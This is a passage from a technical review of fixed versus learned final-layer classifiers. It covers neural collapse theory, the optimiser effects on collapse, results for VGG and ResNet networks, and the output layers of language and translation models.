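The theorem also does not show that gradient descent would find such a network. Hardt and Ma's result about training covers only linear residual networks, which have no ReLU. They prove that if the matrices in the blocks are small enough, the gradient is zero only at the best solution. They leave the non-linear case as an open problem.

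Networks that can express the same functions may still learn differently. Suppose a gradient step could move the feature vector of one picture freely. With an orthonormal classifier, each logit would change in proportion to its own error, y_k − p_k. With a learned classifier, the logits would change in proportion to the errors multiplied by W^T W, which for the W in the example has the rows (4, 2) and (2, 2). Raising one logit then tends to raise the other. If the classifier vectors for "husky" and "wolf" point in similar directions, moving the features of a husky picture toward "husky" also moves them toward "wolf". The absorption argument doesn't show whether this helps or hurts.

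Fitting the training set is also a poor guide to accuracy on new images. In one experiment in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, wide enough networks with a learned classifier fitted every label in CIFAR-10 after the labels were replaced with random ones, and their features still formed a simplex. In another, three optimisers trained the same ResNet-18 on the correct labels. The training features formed a simplex each time, but test accuracy differed notably between the optimisers.

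## What learned classifiers converge to

A learned classifier can end training with class vectors of any length and at any angle. A fixed classifier lacks that freedom, but it loses little accuracy if training always leads to the same arrangement. In *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) tracked the class vectors and features of standard image networks until late in training and found that they approached a simplex, an effect they named neural collapse.

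### The four properties

Neural collapse sets in once a network has stopped making mistakes on its training images. Engineers usually keep training past this point, because the cross-entropy loss can still fall when every answer is right. Papyan and colleagues call this stretch the terminal phase of training and describe four changes during it:

1. The feature vectors of all training images in a class shrink toward one point, the class mean.
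2. After subtraction of their overall average, the class means approach equal lengths and equal angles, which makes them a simplex.
3. Each class vector comes to point in the same direction as its class mean.
4. The network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest to the image's feature vector.

They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, with equally many images in every class and no data augmentation. They tried many learning rates, training 480 networks in total. For each of the 21 pairs of architecture and dataset, they kept the network with the lowest test error in the last epoch.

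For the simplex, they measured how much the vectors differ in length and how far the cosine between each pair is from −1/(K−1). To test the third property, they rescaled W and the matrix of class means to the same overall size and took the squared distance between them. They also divided the spread of features within classes by the spread between classes, and counted the test images for which the classifier and the nearest class mean disagree. All these measures fell during training, and the spread within classes kept falling well after the training error reached zero.

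Papyan and colleagues also report that test accuracy improves during the terminal phase. Between the first epoch without training errors and the last epoch, it rose for 18 of the 21 pairs, and the median change was +0.35 points. It fell for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 (from 77.19% to 76.56%) and for two of the three ImageNet networks, by as much as 2.7 points. Selecting networks by their test error in the last epoch also biases the comparison in favor of that epoch, so these results are weak evidence that collapse improves accuracy.

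It makes sense for training to end in a simplex. Suppose each class's features scatter around a mean of length at most 1, with small random noise of variance σ². The chance of confusing two classes then shrinks roughly as exp(−D²/(8σ²)), where D is the distance between their means. In a simplex, D² is 2K/(K−1) for every pair. Papyan and colleagues prove that, as σ shrinks, no other arrangement makes the error vanish as fast. But for perpendicular means D² is 2, so with a thousand classes the exponent is only 0.1% smaller.

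### The unconstrained features model

A proof that training leads to a simplex has to deal with the feature extractor, whose many layers are hard to analyse. The unconstrained features model leaves it out and treats the feature vector of each training example as a free variable. The justification is that large networks can produce almost any features for their training data. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, by Zhu, Ding and colleagues, studies the choice of W, the features x_i and the biases that minimizes

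average cross-entropy + (λ_W/2) Σ_k |w_k|² + (λ_x/2) Σ_i |x_i|² + (λ_b/2) Σ_k b_k²

The three constants λ set the strength of weight decay. The penalty on the features stands in for weight decay on the earlier layers, which also limits the length of the feature vectors in a real network.

Zhu and colleagues prove that if every class has the same number of examples n and d is at least K, the class vectors form a simplex at every global minimum. All the biases are equal, and the feature vector of every example in class k is

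x_i = √(λ_W / (λ_x n)) · w_k

so the first three properties of neural collapse hold exactly. Nothing in the result depends on what the images show.

The reasoning is easier to follow in terms of the logits than of the vectors:

- For a given W, the loss is a convex function of each feature vector. Replacing the features of a class with their average therefore never raises the loss, and it lowers the penalty unless they were already equal.
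- With d at least K, the problem is also convex in the table of logits, and no class differs from any other. Averaging a best table over all ways of renumbering the classes gives another best table. It has one value for the right class and another for every wrong class.
- Adding a constant to an example's logits doesn't change the softmax, and the penalty is smallest when they sum to zero. The value for a wrong class is then −1/(K−1) times the value for the right one.
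- The cheapest way to produce this table from dot products is to make the features proportional to the class vectors. The dot products between the class vectors then follow the same pattern, which is that of a simplex.

If the penalties are too strong, the best simplex shrinks to length zero. This happens when K√(nλ_Wλ_x) reaches 1.

Zhu and colleagues prove that when d is greater than K, every local minimum is also a global minimum, so training cannot get stuck in a worse one. At every other point where the gradient is zero, the loss curves downward in at least one direction. One example is the point where all class vectors and all features are zero. Each gradient is multiplied by zero there, so gradient descent does not move, but moving a feature vector and its class vector away from zero in the same direction lowers the loss. Gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes such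 points. The proof needs d to exceed K because it uses directions in the feature space that are perpendicular to every class vector. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds for d = K.

To check the stand-in penalty, ResNet-18 was trained with weight decay on only the features and the last layer. Its accuracy was 99.57% on MNIST and 77.92% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.60% and 78.42% with the usual weight decay on all weights.

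### Choosing the orientation in advance

The theorem determines the shape of the classifier but not its orientation, because rotating the class vectors and features together leaves the loss and the penalties unchanged. Each orientation has its own global minimum, and the random starting weights determine which one training approaches.

If all orientations are equally good, an engineer can pick one before training. In the model, this makes the problem easier because the loss is convex in the features once W is fixed. Each feature vector then has a single best position, which by symmetry lies along its class vector. If the fixed vectors have the length that training would have produced, the result is a global minimum of the original problem. Otherwise, the features grow longer or shorter to compensate.

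The argument shows that a network with a fixed simplex can still reach the lowest loss, but not that a real network gets there equally fast. Later experiments found that training toward a preset simplex was slower.

### The test with a fixed simplex

Zhu and colleagues compared fixed and learned classifiers for ResNet-18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for a modified ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation. They trained both versions for 200 epochs with the same recipe and kept the biases trainable. Both versions finished with about the same degree of collapse within classes, match between class vectors and class means, and training and test accuracy. The ResNet-50 reached around 95% accuracy, so the comparison included a strong network. They show no repeated runs, and the frozen layer is very small because there are only ten classes.

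The simplex occupies the first ten of ResNet-18's 512 feature dimensions, which makes the test more demanding than it looks. The other 502 features have no effect on the logits and receive no gradient from the loss. Because the softmax ignores a constant added to all logits, the network's probabilities are the softmax of the first ten features, scaled by √(10/9) ≈ 1.05, plus the biases. This is almost the identity classifier of Qian and colleagues, which deletes the last layer. The network had to put everything about the class into ten features without a junction layer.

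The 20.70% saving in parameters that the paper reports for ResNet-18 comes from a separate experiment, in which Zhu and colleagues reduced the feature dimension to the number of classes, d = K = 10, and trained all the weights, including W. The features still collapsed, and accuracy was on a par with that of the full-width network. The abstract presents this change and the fixed simplex together, but fixing W alone would save only 5,120 of about 11.2 million weights, or 0.05%. Almost all of the saving comes from narrowing the output of the last convolutional layer from 512 channels to 10, which removes 512 × 502 × 9 = 2,313,216 weights. In ResNet-50 the corresponding layer is a smaller part of the network, and the saving is 4.45%.

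Neural collapse also can't be the whole reason fixed classifiers work. The ImageNet networks of Hoffer and colleagues still misclassified many training images when training ended, so they never entered the terminal phase. Yet most of them lost little or no accuracy with a fixed W. The feature extractor can adapt to a given matrix without collapse.

### Optimisers that don't collapse

Zhu and colleagues saw collapse with three optimisers: stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and L-BFGS. They concluded that the choice of algorithm doesn't matter. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, disagree, based on more than 3,900 training runs on small image datasets. In those runs, SGD and Adam led to collapse, but AdamW, which Zhu and colleagues had not tried, did not.

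Plain SGD with weight decay drives the sum of all class vectors toward zero. The factors p_k − y_k in the gradients for the class vectors add up to zero, so the loss never changes this sum, and weight decay shrinks it. Adam and AdamW rescale the gradient for each weight, so the steps for different class vectors no longer cancel and the sum can grow. Adam adds weight decay to the gradient before rescaling, so a growing weight adds a growing decay term to its own gradient, which can eventually reverse the direction of the step. AdamW lacks this correction because it shrinks the weights in a separate operation. For a simplified version of AdamW in the unconstrained features model, Zhao and colleagues prove that the sum settles at a nonzero value, which is larger when weight decay is weaker.

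The table shows the run of each optimiser in which the class vectors best matched the class means. Lower numbers mean stronger collapse.

| Optimiser | Sum of class vectors | Spread within classes | Deviation of class means from a simplex | Mismatch between class vectors and class means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| SGD, separate weight decay | 0.00015 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
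| Adam | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | 8.09 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

AdamW's features collapsed as tightly as any other optimiser's, and their class means were the closest to a simplex. Only its classifier was unusual. But the nonzero sum of its class vectors means that they share an offset, which has no effect under softmax and may account for part of the mismatch in the last column. Zhao and colleagues did not remove this offset before measuring, so their result is weaker evidence against a simplex than it appears. In other runs, with the same settings for every optimiser, AdamW's features were also less collapsed than those of SGD and Adam.

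### Proofs for whole networks

The unconstrained features model ignores the data and the layers that process them. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník et al., 2024) proves collapse for complete networks trained by gradient descent on the squared loss. The networks end in at least two linear layers, as a network with a junction layer does, but both layers are trainable. The first layer must have at least as many units as there are training examples, or 50,000 for CIFAR-10.

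In the proof, training first brings the outputs close to their targets. Weight decay then slowly balances the linear layers, so that W_{l+1}^T W_{l+1} approaches W_l W_l^T for neighbouring layers l and l+1. Once the last two layers are balanced, the features vary only in directions that affect the logits. Two images of the same class already have nearly the same logits, so their features must also be nearly the same.

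This gives the first property of collapse. Explaining the angles between class means also requires that the linear layers together don't stretch some directions far more than others. Balanced layers share any such imbalance equally, so if their product stretches one direction 16 times as much as another, each of four layers does so only by a factor of 2, and each of eight by a factor of 1.41. With many linear layers, the last one stretches all directions almost equally. Jacot and colleagues added up to six linear layers to a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, and the class means came closer to a regular arrangement as the number of layers grew.

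Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) prove in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* that the global optima of these networks, when trained with weight decay, are approximately collapsed, and that the approximation gets tighter as the networks get deeper. The result applies to architectures in current use and to both cross-entropy and squared loss, but it doesn't guarantee that training finds these optima.

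### Perpendicular class means

Jacot and colleagues derive perpendicular class means because their networks have no biases, and with squared loss the bias determines the geometry. Tirer and Bruna had already shown that the class means are perpendicular without a bias and form a simplex when there is a bias without weight decay. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* covers the intermediate case, in which weight decay also applies to the bias.

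Let c = K√(nλ_Wλ_x), which determines whether the best simplex in Zhu and colleagues' model has length zero. The class means form a simplex as long as the weight decay on the bias, λ_b, is at most c/(1 − c). Above that threshold they no longer form a simplex, and the angles between them approach 90 degrees as λ_b grows. For ten classes of 5,000 images with λ_W = 0.01 and λ_x = 0.00001, c is 0.22 and the threshold is 0.29. At twice the threshold, the angle between class means is 93.0 degrees, compared with 96.4 in the simplex. A typical λ_b of 0.0005 is far below the threshold, so the optimum is a simplex.

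Subtracting the average from any of these arrangements gives a simplex. An orthonormal classifier becomes a simplex under softmax in the same way. The alignment of class vectors with class means is less robust because it depends on the targets being 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Rotating the targets rotates the classifier but leaves the features unchanged, so the two no longer line up.

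### More classes than a simplex can hold

Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026), in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, work out what replaces the simplex when K is between d + 2 and 2d. They assume unit-length features and class vectors, no biases, and a constant scale on the logits.

As the scale grows, the loss comes to depend only on the class that is hardest to separate. How separable a class is depends on the distance from its class vector to the smallest convex shape containing all the others. The best classifier maximizes the shortest of these distances. For a simplex, the distance is K/(K−1). With d + 2 or more classes, the shortest distance can't exceed 1, and Alcala and colleagues prove that it equals 1 exactly when every two class vectors are at least 90 degrees apart. They also prove that at this optimum every feature vector coincides with its class vector, so the features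 collapse as they do with a simplex.

Vectors taken from an orthoplex satisfy the condition, but so do other arrangements. Six classes in four dimensions can form two equilateral triangles in perpendicular planes, or a tetrahedron plus a pair of opposite vectors along the remaining axis. These two arrangements are equally good in the limit of infinite scale. At any finite scale their losses differ slightly, and the best arrangement is a set of K − d simplexes at right angles to each other. A small scale favours simplexes of nearly equal size, and a large scale favours one big simplex plus opposite pairs. According to the loss formula, the triangles are better for six classes below a scale of about 2 and the tetrahedron is better above it, which includes the scales common in practice.

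When K is exactly 2d, the only solution is the full orthoplex, the shape that Pernici and colleagues preset for 1,000 classes in 500 dimensions. The theory also explains why halving the number of dimensions reduced their accuracy so little, since the distance falls only from 1.001 for the simplex to 1 for the orthoplex.

ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with 512 features and 1,000 classes, falls in the same range. At a large enough scale, its best class vectors would form 487 opposite pairs and one simplex of 26 classes, with no two vectors less than 90 degrees apart. Qian and colleagues lost 3.3 points of accuracy in this setting with a fixed matrix and no junction layer. Testing a fixed orthoplex in the same network would show how much of that loss came from their choice of matrix.

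For more than 2d classes, some pair must be closer than 90 degrees, and the best arrangement is unknown in most cases.

### Training images and new images

All these results describe the training data. Zhu and colleagues' three optimisers all led to collapse but to different test accuracies. Their explanation is that a large network can produce the same features for its training images in infinitely many ways, and that these solutions process new images differently.

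Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that when a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10, the spread of features within classes fell to almost zero on the training images but not on the test images. When they enlarged the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the test features became more compact and the training features less compact, at least at the point where training stopped. More collapse on the training set therefore went with worse results on new images.

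Complete collapse on new images would even hurt performance on other tasks. Hui and colleagues give the example of a network trained only to tell animals from objects. If its features collapsed to two points, no classifier built on them could distinguish more than two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and accuracy could not exceed 20%. They also trained networks on such two-way tasks and then retrained them on the finer classes, and the networks that had collapsed more before retraining reached lower final accuracy.

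Collapse is not necessary for good accuracy either. Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. The delay let them see which changes accompany the improvement. Networks pushed toward collapse and networks kept from collapsing did equally well on new data. Zhao and colleagues changed Adam into AdamW in small steps over a series of runs on MNIST. The measures of collapse worsened steadily, while validation accuracy hardly changed.

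The same gap between training and test data weakens the case for choosing an arbitrary orientation, since Gao and colleagues found that rotating a fixed classifier changes test accuracy. One possible reason is that a real feature extractor can't rotate its output freely. When a ReLU keeps the features nonnegative, the classifier's orientation determines how many of them matter. With the orientation that Zhu and colleagues chose for ResNet-18, ten features carry all the information about the class, while a randomly rotated simplex uses all 512.

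## Experiments in which a fixed classifier does worse

In Zhu and colleagues' ResNet experiments, a fixed simplex that used only ten of 512 features did not reduce accuracy. The same simplex lowered accuracy by 18 points in a VGG network, an older design without the shortcuts that carry a residual block's input past its layers.

That result comes from *Guiding Neural Collapse*, which compares a learned classifier, a fixed simplex and the moving simplex it proposes. All three methods rescale the features and class vectors to length 1 and multiply the logits by 5. The table gives the median percent test accuracy of five runs after 200 epochs, with the lowest and highest in parentheses. STL-10 is a ten-class photo set with only 5,000 labelled training images.

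| Dataset | Network | Learned | Fixed simplex | Moving simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 83.97 (83.2–84.8) | 84.53 (83.7–84.9) | 84.78 (84.3–85.1) |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG13 | 90.34 (89.1–91.5) | 72.48 (56.9–90.5) | 90.98 (90.6–91.5) |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 51.29 (50.4–51.9) | 48.03 (47.7–49.3) | 50.52 (50.2–51.2) |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG13 | 67.54 (66.4–68.1) | 62.78 (61.6–63.4) | 67.14 (66.8–67.6) |
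| STL-10 | ResNet-50 | 63.60 (61.8–65.2) | 64.33 (63.9–66.5) | 62.75 (60.7–63.0) |
| STL-10 | VGG13 | 81.61 (81.3–81.9) | 79.53 (78.6–80.3) | 79.94 (79.5–80.9) |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 60.02 (59.8–60.7) | 61.47 (61.4–62.0) | 65.36 (65.0–65.7) |

The fixed simplex does worse than the learned classifier in all three VGG rows and in one of the four ResNet rows. In both CIFAR-100 rows, the best run with the fixed simplex is worse than the worst run with a learned classifier, so the difference there is unlikely to be due to chance.

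Most of these accuracies are low for the networks used. Pernici and colleagues reached 77.96% on CIFAR-100 using a ResNet-50 with a learned classifier, 27 points more than here, and a ResNet-18 would normally beat a VGG13 on CIFAR-10. The likely reason is the optimiser, Automatic Gradient Descent, which computes its own step sizes so the learning rate needs no tuning. This optimiser is rarely used, and a fixed classifier might do better or worse with a standard training recipe.

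The optimiser also explains much of the fixed simplex's lead on ImageNet. With Automatic Gradient Descent, a learned classifier needs about 350 epochs to reach 65.5%, but these runs stopped at 200, before it had finished training. The constant scale of 5 is also small for a thousand classes, since even a feature vector that points exactly along its class vector gets a probability of only 13% for that class.

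### Classes that go missing

The VGG13 with a fixed simplex also did badly on its CIFAR-10 training images. Its median training accuracy was 79.36%, against 99.15% with a learned classifier, and its runs ranged from 59.6% to 99.1%. The lowest, median and highest accuracies are close to the 60%, 80% and 100% that a network would score if it learned six, eight or all ten classes and never predicted the rest. The test results are consistent with this, since never predicting two classes would lower the learned classifier's 90.34% to 72.3%, close to the fixed simplex's median of 72.48%.

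The orientation of the simplex is a possible cause. The paper uses the same orientation as Zhu and colleagues, which it calls the canonical direction. With this orientation, only the first K features affect the probabilities, and each corresponds to one class. These are 10 of VGG13's 512 features on CIFAR-10 and 100 of ResNet-50's 2048 features on CIFAR-100.

Each class thus depends on a single unit of the network. If that unit's ReLU outputs zero for every image, no gradient passes through it and the unit stays dead. If two classes have dead units, the difference between their logits is the same for every image, so the network can predict at most one of them. In a residual network, the shortcut adds a signal before the last ReLU, which makes a dead unit less likely. *Guiding Neural Collapse* doesn't report accuracies for individual classes, so this explanation remains a guess.

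A randomly rotated simplex should avoid the problem. It still responds to only K − 1 directions in the feature space, but each direction mixes all the features, so one dead unit has little effect. The paper's appendix compares random and canonical orientations, but only for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the canonical simplex had no shortfall. Repeating the comparison with VGG13 would be an easy and informative test.

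On CIFAR-100 the runs with a fixed simplex differ little from one another, and the loss of accuracy looks more systematic. With VGG13, the fixed classifier was 4.8 points less accurate than the learned one on both the training and test images. The problem is again that the network fits its training data less well in 200 epochs. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Hoffer and colleagues found that fixing the classifier raised the training error but left the validation error unchanged.

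### Moving the simplex to the features

The remedy in *Guiding Neural Collapse* is to give up the preset orientation and let the simplex follow the features. For every batch of images, training goes through these steps:

1. Update a running average of each class's mean feature vector.
2. Subtract the overall mean and scale the resulting d by K matrix, H, to a total size of 1.
3. Find the rotation U that brings a standard simplex S, scaled to the same size, closest to H.
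4. Use the rotated simplex as the classifier for this batch.

The third step minimizes

|H − U S|² + (δ/2) |U − U_prev|²

where U_prev is the previous rotation and δ is 0.001. The second term is necessary because a simplex spans only K − 1 dimensions while U has K columns, so many choices of U give the same class vectors. Without the term, the solution could jump between them from one batch to the next.

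The paper solves this with an iterative method for constrained optimization, but the problem has an exact solution. Because the columns of U are orthonormal, the norm of U S doesn't depend on U. Minimizing the expression therefore means maximizing the inner product of U with the matrix 2 H S^T + δ U_prev, and a singular value decomposition of that matrix gives the best U.

Since U depends on the features, the method also backpropagates through the search for U. In a synthetic test with 200 classes and 1024 features, this raised the memory needed from 1.8 to 70.3 gigabytes. The ImageNet runs omitted this step, and on a small dataset performance was comparable without it.

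With the moving simplex, VGG13 no longer failed on CIFAR-10, and all five runs ended between 90.6% and 91.5%. The moving simplex also recovered most of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-100. It has the same angles as the fixed simplex, so the fixed simplex must have failed because of its orientation, which includes which class gets which vector. Gao and colleagues had already found that orientation changes test accuracy, but their networks all fitted the training data, whereas here a bad orientation prevented that as well. Other methods rotate a simplex to deal with long-tailed data.

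The moving simplex is still no better than a learned classifier on the small datasets. It was ahead by less than a point in the two CIFAR-10 rows and behind by 0.4 to 1.7 points in the other four. It had a clear lead on ImageNet, where it trained much faster and reached 63.40% after only 50 epochs, against 52.64% for the learned classifier.

### VGG networks with a Hadamard classifier

VGG networks also lost accuracy when Pernici and colleagues used Hadamard matrices as fixed classifiers on CIFAR. The networks in the table have 512 features, more than the number of classes, so they avoid the repeated class vectors that ruin narrower Hadamard classifiers.

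| Network | Optimiser | CIFAR-10, learned | CIFAR-10, Hadamard | CIFAR-100, learned | CIFAR-100, Hadamard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | Adam | 92.34 | 90.11 | 68.56 | 63.16 |
| VGG19 | Adam | 92.42 | 88.32 | 68.47 | 64.46 |
| ResNet-50 | SGD | 95.53 | 95.36 | 77.96 | 78.78 |
| SENet-18 | SGD | 95.26 | 95.49 | 77.63 | 77.94 |
| DenseNet-169 | SGD | 95.68 | 95.68 | 79.63 | 79.44 |

The VGG networks lost 2.2 to 5.4 points, while the largest loss among the other three was 0.19. A dead unit can't be the cause, because every entry of a Hadamard matrix is +1 or −1, so every feature contributes to every logit.

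The two groups also used different optimisers, but Adam alone probably isn't the cause. On ImageNet, Pernici and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169 with Adam at the same starting learning rate, and the Hadamard classifier lost almost no accuracy. The remaining explanations are the VGG architecture itself or its combination with Adam. One possible reason is that VGG has no shortcut connections. Without a trained last layer, the late convolutional layers have to adapt their output to the fixed matrix, and this may be easier for layers that add a correction than for layers that have to produce the whole output.

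Pernici and colleagues conjecture instead that a Hadamard classifier lacks the symmetry of a polytope, so the terms of its loss differ in size. This can't be right at full width, because the class vectors are then perpendicular and equally long, which makes the classifier equivalent to a simplex under softmax.

Their simplex networks avoid the shortfall, but they have a junction layer. A junction layer also nearly closes the gap for the Hadamard classifier. With one that reduced the features to nine dimensions, VGG19 on CIFAR-10 reached 92.37% with a Hadamard matrix and 92.60% with a learned classifier. VGG networks seem to need a trained linear layer near the end, though not necessarily as the last layer.

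### Language models

A language model is also a classifier. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, so its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. The vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the model has features, and many tokens are similar in meaning or grammar.

Hoffer and colleagues tried fixing the last layer of such a model, a recurrent network with 512 features, on the WikiText-2 collection of Wikipedia articles. Because the vocabulary has about 33,000 words, the network needs 17 million weights for its last layer and another 17 million for its input table, which holds a vector for each word the network reads. They replaced both with fixed vectors, which removed 89% of the model's parameters.

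Random orthogonal vectors gave poor results, but the paper gives no figures for them. Fixed word2vec vectors, which put words with similar uses close together, gave a perplexity of 81.2, against 74.1 for the fully learned model. Perplexity is e raised to the average cross-entropy loss, so lower is better, and the gap corresponds to a difference of 0.09 in the loss. A perplexity of 74.1 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 74 equally likely words.

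The experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from the last layer, because the input table was fixed as well. A separate program had also learned the word2vec vectors from text, so they weren't arbitrary. Hoffer and colleagues attribute the result to the relations between words and their unequal frequencies. They add that training with a fixed orthogonal classifier may be hard whenever classes are strongly correlated.

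Random class vectors make it hard to raise the logits of many related classes at once, as a model must do after "She put the book on the", where hundreds of nouns are possible. Suppose the class vectors are random and have length 1, and the feature vector is the average of n of them, rescaled to length 1. Each of the n words then gets a logit of about 1/√n, while any other word gets a logit of about 0.044 in size by chance if there are 512 features. With five words, the intended logits are about 0.45 and stand out clearly, but with 500 they are about 0.045, roughly the size of the chance logits. Learned class vectors can avoid this by giving all nouns a shared component, so that one direction in the feature space raises all their logits together.

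He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found that trained language models do develop this kind of structure. Using public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of transformer models, they tested whether a simple classifier could recognize a word's membership in 35 dictionary categories, such as nouns for animals, from its output vector. In the smallest model they studied, accuracy rose from 50% (chance) to 87% over training. All 35 categories were recognizable by step 1000, less than 1% of the way through training.

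### Weight tying

Hoffer and colleagues took weight tying, which uses the same matrix for a language model's input table and its last layer, as support for fixed classifiers. They reasoned that the last layer is largely redundant if it can share its weights with another part of the network without hurting performance. But a tied matrix is still trained, and later work suggests that training shapes it mostly for use as the last layer.

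In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the billion-parameter model OLMo-1B, one with tied input and output matrices and one with separate matrices. After the best linear alignment, the tied vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output vectors and 0.53 with its input vectors. The two versions were trained on somewhat different data, but in a second pair of models the tied vectors were also more similar to the output vectors than to the input vectors.

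This happens because the gradients from the output side are much larger early in training. The same imbalance appears in the untied model. After 20,000 steps, its output vectors had an average cosine of 0.56 with their starting values, compared with 0.87 for its input vectors. So if either matrix in a language model is nearly redundant, it is the input table.

Larger models have also moved away from tying. Lopardo and colleagues note that Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie the matrices, while those with 8 billion or more keep them separate. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 among the small and medium models that still tie, and DeepSeek-V3 among the large ones that don't. The savings from tying matter less in larger models, since the two matrices make up 73% of the parameters in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million, but 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter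 one.

Experiments with frozen input tables support the same conclusion. In *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026), models that received a fixed binary code for each token reached a validation perplexity of 2.36, slightly better than the 2.44 of models with a learned table, but did slightly worse at predicting a passage's last word. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) also fixes the input codes but keeps a full, separate and trainable last layer. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *onóna*, moved further from a fixed classifier. Their models still tie the input and output weights, but they use two tables instead of one and mix the two resulting softmax distributions, which lowered the validation loss in 11 of 12 comparisons.

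### Errors that never reach the features

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have frozen the whole last layer of a transformer language model and compared it with a learned one, but several are similar enough to suggest what would happen.

Backpropagation multiplies the K errors p_k − y_k by W to get a gradient for the d features. When K is much larger than d, W maps most error patterns to nearly zero. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) found that between 95% and 99% of the size of the error signal does not reach the features in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3. They consider this a serious flaw of current language models.

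Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, objects that the missing part of the error signal is not wasted, because it still updates W. With a fixed classifier it would be wasted, and a language model would lose nearly all of its error signal, unlike most of the image classifiers discussed so far. If the class vectors span K − 1 dimensions after their average is subtracted, as they do in a simplex, W can lose only an error pattern that is equal for all classes. Errors that sum to zero contain no such part, so an image classifier with a fixed simplex loses none of the error signal.

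Murugan tested how much the missing part matters by removing it from the update of W while leaving the gradient for the features unchanged. The model was a small transformer with 32 features that predicts text one byte at a time, so it has 256 classes. Removing the part raised the validation loss, averaged over three runs, from 2.26 to 2.89, which nearly doubles the perplexity, from 9.6 to 17.9.

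With plain gradient descent, this intervention is equivalent to training a junction layer in front of a fixed random classifier. The restricted updates can only recombine the logit patterns that the starting matrix could already produce, so W always equals its random starting value multiplied by a trainable 32 by 32 matrix. An optimiser that rescales each weight separately, such as Adam, would break the exact equivalence. Freezing the layer outright would also remove the trainable matrix, so it would probably raise this model's loss by more than 0.63.

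Reducing the rank of the last layer, meaning the number of independent directions it can use, also hurts performance. Godey and Artzi trained models with about 2 billion parameters that differed only in this rank. The model with rank 4096 needed a sixteenth of the training text to match the final loss of the model with rank 32. They attribute the difference to the loss of gradient, but Murugan tested the effects of the gradient and the layer separately in a small model with 8,192 tokens. Halving the rank of the gradient alone raised the loss by 0.06, while halving the rank of the layer itself raised it by 0.18, so most of the damage came from the layer's reduced ability to express predictions. On ImageNet, however, halving the number of directions with an orthoplex lowered accuracy by at most half a point.

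The last layer's learning rate matters less than whether the layer is trained at all. He and colleagues trained small transformers with 31 million parameters, setting the last layer's learning rate to a quarter of the usual value, the usual value or four times that value. Early in training, the loss was 2.08 lower with the highest rate than with the lowest. After 10 billion tokens, all their models were within 0.06 of each other. Even the slowest last layer had time to catch up, which a frozen one never does. They ran each version only once, however, and a difference of 0.06 is two thirds of the gap that Hoffer and colleagues found with fixed word2vec vectors.

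### Random output vectors in translation

The best result for fixed random vectors in text comes from machine translation. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Target Embeddings for Continuous-Output Neural Machine Translation* (Tokarchuk and Niculae, 2023) trains transformers to output a vector for each token of the translation and picks the token whose fixed vector is nearest in angle. The loss is 1 minus the cosine between the output and the correct token's vector. As with the loss of Mettes and colleagues, the token vectors have to stay fixed because learned ones could all become identical.

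The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation, so higher is better. The pre-trained vectors come from the last layer of an ordinary translation model.

| Translation | Training sentences | Learned last layer with softmax | Fixed pre-trained vectors | Fixed random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Turkish | 207,000 | 12.3 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| Romanian to English | 612,000 | 31.7 | 29.0 | 28.8 |
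| English to German | 9.1 million | 33.1 | 29.2 | 31.8 |

The random vectors lost 3.4 points with the least data and 1.3 with the most. For German they beat the pre-trained vectors, which scored at most 31.3 with greedy decoding. So the lack of meaning in random vectors hurts less when there is plenty of data. The learned model also used a different loss, so the gap includes the effect of that difference.

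The one advantage of random vectors was that they recognized rare tokens better than both the pre-trained vectors and the learned last layer. In the pre-trained set, most rare tokens had almost the same vector as some other rare token, because the training data had too few examples to separate them. Random vectors are equally spread out for common and rare tokens. Mixing the two kinds, with a weight of 0.9 on the pre-trained vectors, gave scores of 32.0 for German and 29.5 for Romanian.

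Tokarchuk and Niculae warn that the result may not hold for language modelling. A translation model receives the source sentence, which narrows down the next word far more than the preceding text alone does. It therefore rarely has to raise hundreds of logits at once, the case in which random vectors do worst.

### A task with its own geometry

Sometimes the relations between classes are exact. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, studied networks that learn addition modulo 97, in which 90 + 10 gives 3. Each of the 97 answers is a class, and all are equally common, so neural collapse would predict that the class vectors form a simplex in 96 dimensions. The learned class vectors instead lie on a two-dimensional circle, in an order that follows the addition rule. The vectors for the input numbers also form a circle.

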